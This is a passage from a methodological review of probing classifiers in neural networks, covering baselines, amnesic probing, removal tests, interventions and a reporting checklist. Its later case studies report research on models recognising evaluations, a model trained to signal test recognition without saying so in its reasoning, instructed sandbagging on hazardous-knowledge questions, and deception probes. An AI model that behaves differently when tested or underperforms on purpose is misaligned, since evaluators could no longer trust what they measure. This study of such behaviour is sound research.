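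A noise ceiling also doesn't provide a floor. A model could reach 80% of the ceiling in a visual area by tracking brightness and edges, so a high normalised score doesn't show that the model captures anything more sophisticated. Garg added a floor to an analysis of recordings from a brain area that senses the position of the arm, made while a device pushed an animal's hand. The target was the change in force just after each push. The floor was a prediction from the hand's position, movement and force before the push, and it explained only about 10% of the variance. When the direction and strength of the push were added, the prediction explained almost all of the variance. Neural activity recovered 72% of the gap between these two results for force in one direction and 53% in the other. The upper result isn't a true ceiling, because the brain may have information about the arm that the experimenters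 did not measure.

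## Testing whether the network uses the information

A probe can pass every check so far and still read information that the rest of the network ignores. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the second number records whether a statement is true, and every later layer gives it a weight of zero. A probe would score 100% because it learns its own weights and can use the second number, but changing that number could never change the network's output.

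### Decodable patterns in the brain

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, use the term "decoder's dictum" for the usual inference that if information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity, the pattern probably represents that information. They argue that the dictum is false because a decoder can exploit a difference between patterns that no other part of the brain responds to. Under Kriegeskorte and Douglas's definition, a pattern represents something only if it conveys the information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour.

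Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) tested whether the brain uses decodable information by comparing trials on which people categorised objects correctly with trials on which they made mistakes. They could decode the object's category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital complex, an area involved in recognising objects. The pattern was stronger on correct trials only in the lateral occipital complex. They concluded that the brain reads out only some of the decodable patterns during the task.

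This is better evidence of use than decoding alone, but it is still a correlation. A lapse of attention could both weaken the pattern and cause the mistake. The result for early visual areas doesn't show that the information there goes unused, because most of the input to the lateral occipital complex passes through them. In an artificial network, researchers can change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

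### Properties that the task never needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task where a property could not help, then checked whether probes could still read it. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. They trained a second network on the same number of ordinary pairs. They made similar versions in which every subject or every object was singular.

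These are the probes' accuracies for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probe can't have reached these scores by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in its test set did not carry it in the training set. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the networks started with random word vectors and trained on the full dataset, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random vectors, though, accuracy was almost the same whether or not tense had varied in training. A parser had sorted the sentences, and its tense labels matched the standard ones only 89% of the time, so the training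 data meant to have no variation in tense probably still contained a few present-tense sentences.

Ravichander and colleagues removed that doubt with an artificial task. They trained a network to judge whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, yet probes could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well, but the *c* was harder to detect in their hidden states. Training rewards correct answers, so a network with spare capacity gains little by discarding irrelevant information.

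### Removing a direction and running the network

The usual test for use removes the property from the hidden states and lets the network finish its computation:

1. Train a linear probe at some layer and scale its weights to length 1, which gives a direction *ŵ*.
2. Run the network on new inputs, and at that layer replace each hidden state *h* with its projection:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

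3. Let the later layers continue from *h*′, and measure how much the network's own accuracy drops.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with random directions, removing as many as in the real test.

For example, if *h* = (3, 1) and *ŵ* = (0.6, 0.8), then *h*·*ŵ* is 2.6 and *h*′ is (1.44, −1.08). The old probe's weighted sum is now 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0, and it is also 0 for every other input. This projection is similar to the one used to erase a confound, but here the test measures the network's behaviour instead of a second probe's accuracy.

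Step 4 is necessary because any damage to the hidden states can lower accuracy. Accuracy must drop more than it does with random directions to count as evidence that the network uses the property.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this test to find out which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict words. Removing one probe's directions rarely removes all the information about a property, so they used iterative nullspace projection. They trained a probe, projected out its directions, and repeated this on what was left until a new probe scored within one point of the majority-class baseline. Removing part of speech, which had 12 classes, took 22 rounds of 12 directions each, or 264 directions in total.

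The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words after removal from its final hidden states, which have 768 numbers. It was about 94% beforehand.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
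| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The last two rows are the clearest case of information that a probe can decode but BERT does not seem to use. Probes found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the majority class, but removing this information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Earlier layers may still use phrase boundaries, since removing them from the middle layers made predictions somewhat worse when the word to be predicted was masked.

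Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations, parts of speech and names all matter for predicting words, but the evidence for grammatical relations is weak. Removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions at random destroyed most of its accuracy, and choosing the directions with a probe lowered it by only five more points. When BERT had to predict hidden words, both kinds of removal left the same accuracy, 4.67%. By the researchers' own rule, there is no evidence that the model uses the information if random removal does as much damage.

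The result for parts of speech is much stronger. Every figure in the table comes from tests in which BERT could see the word it was predicting, so the task was close to copying. With the word hidden, BERT's accuracy was 57.0%. Removing information about 12 part-of-speech classes lowered it to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. The errors were also the kind expected if BERT uses parts of speech. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%, and BERT began to put words like "rotate" where "and" belonged.

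A second control tests whether the procedure removed anything besides the property. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had removed other information too. For the other properties, it recovered to between 92.7% and 97.0% or slightly more. Full recovery would mean exceeding the original 94% by three to four points, because adding the labels without removing anything improved accuracy by that much. By that standard, accuracy for the 45-class parts of speech did not recover fully either.

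Removal at one layer can also be temporary. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information (12 classes) from one of BERT's first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on later layers was only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The projection removes what a linear probe can read, but later layers are nonlinear and can make information that remains readable again.

### When removal takes too much and too little

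Removing a property, like erasing a confound, can also damage anything correlated with it, and a comparison with random directions does not rule this out. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that such damage can occur even when the property's own features predict its label perfectly.

In the small example below, each hidden state has two numbers. The sign of the first gives the property, and the sign of the second gives the answer to the network's task. The network reads only the second number, so it does not use the property.

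| Before: property | Before: task | After: property | After: task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

A probe that uses only the first number classifies every example correctly, and the nearest examples are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights both numbers equally is also always correct, but every example is at a distance of √2, or about 1.41, from its boundary. Training for the widest gap therefore produces the second probe, and logistic regression without a penalty on large weights approaches the same solution if it runs long enough.

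Projecting out this probe's direction gives the last two columns. The network now gets a zero for the first two examples and can do no better than chance on them, so we would conclude from a removal test that it had used the property. The property is still readable in the other two examples. A second round of projection would remove it there too, but would also set every number to zero.

Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained language models. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "nobody" and "never" are common in contradictions, so the researchers used training data in which the presence of such words never varied and therefore could not help the classifier. They then removed negation by iterative nullspace projection. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated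 in the data used for removal. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation.

The exception was the dataset in which the two were uncorrelated, so it makes sense to balance the data before fitting the probes used for removal. Balancing isn't always enough, because in an artificial dataset accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation Kumar and colleagues tried. Stopping as soon as accuracy starts to fall isn't safe either, because the early rounds mix the two sets of features. In one case, stopping early left a classifier that depended more on the unwanted property than before. Kumar and colleagues recommend checking that any removal method leaves a classifier unchanged if that classifier is known not to use the property.

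### Refitting the probe after removal

Many researchers remove only the direction their probe found. They take a large drop in the network's accuracy as evidence that the network relies on the property, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. Both interpretations assume that removing the direction removed the property, and *Refit the Probe* checks that assumption.

The experiments used small networks with 128 numbers in each hidden state. Five architectures each learned three tasks: tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity), combining rearrangements of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Four training runs for each pairing of architecture and task gave 60 networks. After the probe's direction was projected out, a new probe trained on the altered hidden states had an accuracy within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of the 60 networks.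 For brackets in a transformer, both probes had an accuracy of 1.000.

Removing one direction may not remove a property, because a network can store it more than once. Suppose the property is *y* and the hidden state is *h* = (*y*, *y*). If the probe uses the first number, projecting it out leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read *y* from the second. The network will fail if it uses the first number and be unaffected if it uses the second, but the property is still there in both cases. The experiments found both patterns. On brackets, removing one direction lowered task accuracy by nearly a third in some networks, although a new probe did as well as before. On the other two tasks, the main text gives drops of at most 4.9%, but an appendix lists 19% and 32% for two of the parity networks. The sizes of these drops are therefore uncertain, but the refitting result doesn't depend on them.

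The paper then removed up to 100 directions by iterative nullspace projection and compared the damage with that from random subspaces of the same size. It measured damage as a share of what the network could lose:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after removal}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

The table gives averages over four runs for five of the 15 combinations. Mamba and LSTM are recurrent architectures, which process a sequence one step at a time.

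| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe (chance) | Relative drop | Drop, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Rearrangements, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 (0.17) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |

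The first two rows show a successful test. A new probe is at chance, the network loses nearly all its accuracy, and random removal does almost no harm. But this is weaker evidence of use than it seems, because the property in these experiments was the network's own answer, and for these rows the paper removed it at the last layer. An output layer is much like a linear probe, so once no linear probe can read the answer, the network is unlikely to give it. The test would be more demanding for a property that the network might compute on the way to its answer.

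The LSTM fails the paper's own check, because a new probe could still decode parity with 86% accuracy when the network had lost almost all its ability to output it. The drop in the network's performance therefore measures how sensitive it is to losing parity in a particular format, as it does for a single direction. In 12 of the 15 combinations, some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before a new probe fell to chance.

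For Mamba, the results varied widely between runs, which the average doesn't show. In one run, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, but the network still solved the task. Because this was the last layer, the answer must still have been in the hidden state in a form that a linear probe could not read. Therefore, even if removing all the linearly readable information about a property doesn't change a network's behaviour, this doesn't show that the network doesn't use the property.

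On brackets, 100 directions make up most of the hidden state, so removing 100 random directions is also destructive. When only 32 directions were removed, the transformer's relative drop was 0.83, compared with 0.04 for a random subspace. The comparison is most informative when the subspace is small enough that removing a random one does almost no harm.

*Refit the Probe* ran several further checks that apply to any removal test:

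- Match the variance. Random directions usually carry less variation than the probe's direction, which could explain why they do less harm. Random directions with about the same variance never produced a relative drop above 0.004.
- Check that the direction carries any variation. In a pretrained Mamba model, the parity probe's direction varied no more than a random one, so its drop of 0.02% had no meaning.
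- Read and alter the same activations. Some software returns the last hidden state after a normalisation step, while the intervention changes it before that step.
- Fix the rule for choosing a layer. On brackets, several layers tied for the best probe score. In one network, removal cost 12 to 14% at one of these layers and nothing at the next.

The layer where a property is easiest to read may not be the layer where removing it does the most damage. In Pythia-160M, the bracket probe was most accurate at the last of 12 layers, but removing its direction did the most damage four layers earlier. Because this comparison used single directions, it shows where the network is fragile, which may not be where it uses the property.

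### Null models for interventions

Another kind of intervention swaps information between inputs. Suppose a language model has to complete "Anna and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to". One hypothesis is that the model represents whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and then outputs the other name. To test this, a researcher replaces the part of the hidden state thought to hold this information with the same part from a sentence in which the first person is the giver. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer "Ben". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted result.

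The researcher must first find the relevant part of the hidden state. A trained function, the alignment map, converts the hidden state into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. The researcher swaps those coordinates, converts the result back into a hidden state and runs the rest of the model. Most studies restrict the map to a rotation or another linear function.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, and under fairly mild conditions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map aligns the two. The argument resembles the one about probes of unlimited power. If every input has its own hidden state, a flexible enough map can identify the input from that state and substitute whichever hidden state produces the desired output.

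Their experiments go further than the theorem, because the alignment also worked on networks that could not do the task. With a nonlinear map, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% on the task with the two names, so the map, rather than the model, may have solved it. A further test suggests that the map had at least learned the particular names, because accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in its training data. Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, they came close to 100% only at the end of training. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have solved part of the task.

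Swapping experiments therefore need the same baselines as probes. The researcher should train a new alignment map on an untrained network and test every map on items it has not seen. An untrained network is of little use for removal tests because its accuracy is already near chance. The better null model is Kumar and colleagues' classifier, which was trained on a task that did not require the property.

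### What each result adds to probe accuracy

How much a removal test adds depends on whether a new probe can still read the property afterwards.

| | Behaviour worsens more than with random removal | Behaviour does not change |
|---|---|---|
| New probe at chance | The network depends on the removed directions, which carry the property or something correlated with it | The network doesn't need the property in linear form at this layer |
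| New probe still accurate | The network is sensitive to this format, but may not need the property | The test gives no evidence about use |

A positive result in the top row links the information to the network's output, which probe accuracy alone does not do. The link is convincing if the data were balanced and the same procedure doesn't impair a network that doesn't use the property. The result does not show where in the network the computation happens. Ivanova and colleagues point out that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer will impair a network even if the network only processes that information several layers later.

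A negative result in the top row is enough to refute a claim that the output depends on one particular linear representation of the property. It is weaker evidence than a positive result, because the network may still use a nonlinear trace of the property or rebuild it from other information.

Belinkov contrasts amnesic probing with a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues, who adjusted a language model's hidden states to make a probe for singular and plural more accurate. The model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement, and Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can identify features a model uses. Elazar and colleagues concluded from amnesic probing that probes don't always do so. Both can be true, since a model may use one decodable property and ignore another. An improvement is harder to produce by accident than a drop, because almost any damage lowers accuracy.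 But an adjustment guided by the correct label adds information, so the improvement shows that the later layers respond to the property but doesn't show how much they relied on it before.

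## Judging a probe result: worked cases

Few probing studies run every check, so readers have to work out which explanations of a score remain possible. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) predicts whether a language model will answer a request or ask for clarification. *Excess Separability* looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions in training. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect whether a model distinguishes tests from real use. The table shows which checks each study ran.

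| Check | Jalal-Kamali | *Excess Separability* | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Nested cross-validation | Cross-validation, with matched or randomised sets | New data, but also used to choose the layer |
| Chance | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC and a random direction |
| Shuffle | 200 per layer | Yes | No |
| Confounds | A smaller model | A placebo comparison | Length and special characters |
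| Probe capacity | Linear probe, no control task | Linear probe, random labels | Difference of averages, no control task |
| Untrained network | No | No | No |
| Input alone | No text classifier | Yes | No word-based classifier |
| Use | Adding and removing a direction | No | Adding a direction |

### Predicting a request for clarification

Jalal-Kamali gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 100 requests such as "Comfort a friend whose father just passed away." The model asked for clarification on 42 and answered the other 58. Five other language models labelled each reply by majority vote. The probe predicted the label from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

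The nested cross-validation is sound, but Jalal-Kamali doesn't report grouping similar requests, so if several involve bereavement, for example, they could be on both sides of the split. The labels are fairly stable. When Jalal-Kamali reran the model on 50 of the requests, 48 replies got the same label.

Jalal-Kamali probed 20 layers, tested each one separately, and found a peak balanced accuracy of 0.866. Chance is a poor explanation for this result. With only 200 shuffles, no layer could pass a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, but the real score was higher than every shuffled score in all 16 probed layers from layer 16 onward. A lucky choice of layer can't explain that. From layer 36 to layer 76, the score stayed between 0.83 and 0.87, which is a better summary than the peak.

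The most revealing check controlled for the requests themselves. Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a much smaller model that had not written any of the replies. This probe scored 0.72, and its lead over chance was 60% of the lead achieved with the larger model. The small model's hidden states contain no record of the large model's decisions, so its probe was probably detecting how ambiguous each request was.

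Jalal-Kamali concludes that ambiguity alone does not explain the remaining gap of about 14 points, but concedes that the larger model may simply represent the request in more detail. The main alternative, that the larger model represents ambiguity better, could therefore still account for the whole gap. With only 100 requests, the gap also has a 95% interval of roughly 11 points either way, if the two probes' errors are independent.

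Two easy checks would help. A text classifier trained on the requests would show how well their wording alone predicts Llama's choices. The study also has labels for other models, including Claude Opus 4.7, which asked for clarification on 60 of the same requests. If a probe on Llama's hidden states predicted Opus's choices as well as Llama's own, it would probably be detecting ambiguity in the requests.

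Jalal-Kamali then tested whether the model uses the information. Subtracting the average hidden state of answered requests from that of clarified ones, at layer 40 and on half of the requests, gave a direction. Adding this direction at every token changed the model's behaviour on the other half:

| Strength of the push | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies asking for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

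The strongest push was about as long as a typical hidden state at that layer (12.1). Jalal-Kamali does not report a test with a random direction for this experiment, but general damage would be unlikely to raise the rate when the push has one sign and lower it when the push has the other.

Removing the direction at all 80 layers cut the number of clarifying replies from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 with the two halves exchanged. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 clarifying replies, respectively. This changed the wording of most replies, so it did have an effect, but not on this behaviour. Jalal-Kamali did not match the variance of the random direction or train a new probe after the removal, so the test does not show whether the information was gone.

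The evidence supports the claim that Llama's hidden states predict whether it will ask for clarification, and that a direction in them influences whether it does. The interventions don't establish whether this direction represents a decision to ask or the ambiguity of the request. If Llama asks because it detects ambiguity, changing its representation of ambiguity would also change whether it asks.

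### Detecting benchmark contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data. A high score may then reflect memory. A probe might detect contamination by separating the suspect questions from similar ones the model has never seen, but it could also be using some other difference between the two sets.

*Excess Separability* therefore uses a two-part control. The researcher first reruns the analysis with random labels to check for leaks in the procedure, then builds the strongest possible classifier from surface features. These features include average token embeddings, character sequences, length, punctuation, and word probabilities from a different language model that has not seen the texts.

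On WikiMIA, a dataset for testing contamination detectors, the surface classifier reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.86 without using the model under test. WikiMIA's "seen" texts are older than its "unseen" ones, so their topics and vocabulary differ. A probe's success on this dataset is therefore not evidence that the model memorised the texts.

Subtracting the surface classifier's score from the probe's can fail badly, as simulations with no contamination show. A surface classifier with 96 features scored 0.652, while one with 1,200 features scored only 0.570 because it was harder to fit with a few hundred examples. That lower score made the probe's lead look bigger. When the test used the largest lead across layers, its false-positive rate was 3% with the smaller classifier and 99% with the larger one.

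The paper instead tests how the probe's accuracy changes with depth:

$$T = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\left(\text{BA}_\ell - \text{BA}_\ell^{\text{placebo}}\right), \qquad \sum_{\ell} w_\ell = 0$$

BA<sub>ℓ</sub> is the balanced accuracy at layer ℓ. The placebo is the accuracy of a probe that separates two groups of unseen questions, chosen to differ in surface features about as much as the real sets do. The weights *w*<sub>ℓ</sub> rise with depth, so *T* is positive if accuracy increases towards the later layers more than it does for the placebo. Because the weights sum to zero, subtracting the same control score from every layer does not change *T*.

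The strictest test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model that another research group had deliberately contaminated by adding randomly chosen questions from PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, to its training data. Random selection makes the added and withheld questions comparable, and the surface classifier scored close to 0.5 on them.

| Data | Surface classifier | *p*, placebo treated as exact | *p*, placebo treated as an estimate |
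|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training and validation texts, four comparisons | 0.49–0.52 | 0.94–1.00 | Not reported |
| PIQA, 7 copies, full text | 0.514 | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| PIQA, 7 copies, question only | 0.509 | 0.909 | 0.803 |
| PIQA, 50 copies, full text | 0.515 | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| PIQA, 50 copies, question only | 0.508 | 0.080 | 0.221 |

One result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when the test included variation from the random split that the placebo depends on. The original permutation test had kept that split fixed. Across eight new splits, the placebo's contribution to *T* had a standard deviation 1.3 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. The pattern was already suspicious, since 50 copies should leave a stronger trace than seven.

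The results don't support a claim of contamination, even for a model known to have seen the questions. They are also only weak evidence that the model retains no trace of the questions. In simulations, the test's chance of detecting a real effect fell from 83% to 45% when the surface feature used to build the placebo poorly matched the real difference between the sets.

A copy of the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained without the inserted questions would be a more useful addition here than an untrained network, because a probe on that copy would show directly how much the texts alone contribute. Showing that a model saw the questions doesn't require an intervention, but showing that this raised its benchmark score would require evidence about its answers.

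### Detecting awareness of being tested

Nguyen and colleagues studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. To build their preferred probe, they asked the model whether it was aware of being evaluated, supplied "Yes" or "No" as its answer, and took the difference between the average hidden states for the two answers. They then scored this direction on prompts labeled "testing" or "deployment" in a public dataset.

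Nguyen and colleagues' probe for evaluation awareness reached an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction at the same layer scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness rather than spurious correlations. But they had picked the probe's layer as the best of 80 using the same prompts, and they did not select the random direction this way. The prompts could also differ in many ways other than length and special characters.

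#### Wording

The "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the "deployment" prompts are requests from real users. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier to tell them apart using word counts and got an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 for shuffled labels. Words such as "choices" distinguished the testing prompts. The result shows that a direction could score well just by responding to the format or source of a prompt. Noël points out that it does not show that a text classifier beats the probe, because only the classifier was trained on the dataset's labels.

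Noël tested how well a meaningless direction can do by reanalysing results for four Qwen2.5 models from a 2026 study by Archit Manek, which had also built directions from pairs of answers. For each pair, Noël tossed a coin to decide whether to swap the labels, then chose the best layer as the original study had done. The score was the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, above or below. On average, the meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

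For Qwen2.5-7B, the published distance was 0.190, but meaningless directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt layout. A single random direction at one layer is therefore too weak a baseline. These figures don't show that Nguyen and colleagues' score is spurious, because its distance is 0.316 and their model is much larger.

The wording of the training prompts matters too. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put the same tasks inside all 36 combinations. Across the four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the combination. The wording could therefore determine whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine wordings, even if the models differ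 as much as the published scores suggest.

#### Format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from context in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained the usual probe to distinguish benchmark questions from user prompts of similar length, then tested it on user prompts rewritten as benchmark questions and on opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. A second probe was trained on both formats in both classes. The table gives the percentage of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

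| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines | User prompts | Rewritten user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Both formats in each class | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first row shows that format can determine the usual probe's output. In the second row, the probe could have learned to recognise the source dataset, since all the dialogue lines came from one dataset and all the user prompts from another. This explanation is simpler than Devbunova's, which is that balanced training lets a probe learn the context. An opening line of dialogue also contains little evidence that the model is being tested.

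#### Labelling

The label "deployment" describes where a prompt came from. If a user's request looks like an exam question, a model might reasonably classify it as a test, and a probe that detected that classification would be marked wrong. Scoring the probe fairly requires labels for how the model classified each prompt.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create such labels in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign "§" in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, 14.8% of replies to real user conversations, and only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Labels based on the prompt's source would therefore have been wrong for nearly all of HarmBench.

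When Donnelly and colleagues told the model that it was being evaluated, the sign's rate on HarmBench rose to 94.3%, so the sign depends on more than format. With the sign as the label, none of their ten linear probes was reliable. Nguyen and colleagues' probe scored well above chance on source labels, but the comparison isn't exact because Donnelly and colleagues built their probes on the original model, and the extra training may have changed how the model represents tests. The sign is also a trained behaviour that may not match what an ordinary model recognises.

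#### Use

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether their direction affects behaviour. They instructed Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. This result gives no evidence that the model relies on the direction when it underperforms. It doesn't rule out that the direction affects other behaviour, and a direction that is good for reading a property may be poor for changing it.

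The direction ranks this dataset's testing prompts above its deployment prompts much better than length or special characters do, but the evidence does not establish that it measures whether the model recognises a test. Nguyen and colleagues found that, in three of four deception datasets, the probe classified 81% to 100% of prompts as test-like, and suggested that such tests look artificial to models. But the probe may only have detected that those prompts are worded or formatted differently from ordinary requests.

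### A reporting checklist

Testing a probe on a few new examples can seriously undermine its result. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) recommend negative controls, which are examples that resemble the target on the surface but lack the property. They tested two published deception probes on honest replies that contained false statements or fictional lies. The probes falsely flagged 87% to 100% of the replies in several sets, including sarcasm and actors reciting a line. The false alarm rate was below 36% on translations and paraphrases of lies.

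Researchers should also report the exact procedure. Noël tried 12 versions of one analysis that all fit its published description but differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variation in scores, an order of magnitude more than the choice of model did.

The checklist below starts with easy checks that can invalidate a claim. Steps 1 to 4 need only the inputs and labels, so a researcher can complete them before extracting any activations. Developers who only need a working monitor can skip steps 10 and 11, but step 6 is essential for them.

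| Step | What to report | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and labels | Whether the claim is that the network makes the property readable, computes it or uses it; the source and reliability of the labels | The labels describe something else, such as the source of a prompt |
| 2. Chance | Class sizes, majority-class score and number of independent items | The score is close to what a constant answer would get |
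| 3. Split | What is new in the test set, and any items or groups on both sides | Related examples cross the split |
| 4. Input alone | Scores for length, format and a text classifier on the same folds | The text classifier predicts the labels almost perfectly |
| 5. Search | Every layer, token position, prompt wording and setting tried, and the data used to choose | The test set influenced the choice |
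| 6. New conditions | Scores on each new source and format, and false alarms on negative controls | The probe follows the format or topic |
| 7. Shuffles | What the researcher shuffled, how often, and the p-value corrected for the search | Shuffled labels often score as high |
| 8. Confounds | Scores on balanced data, or after removing the confound within folds | The score falls to what the confound alone predicts |
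| 9. Probe capacity | Control-task accuracy if items recur, and a comparison of simple and flexible probes | Extra capacity helps mainly on the control task |
| 10. Untrained networks | Scores for several random networks, with the same search over layers | Training adds little or nothing |
| 11. Use | Effects of adding or removing the direction, with random directions and a new probe for comparison | Random directions have the same effect |
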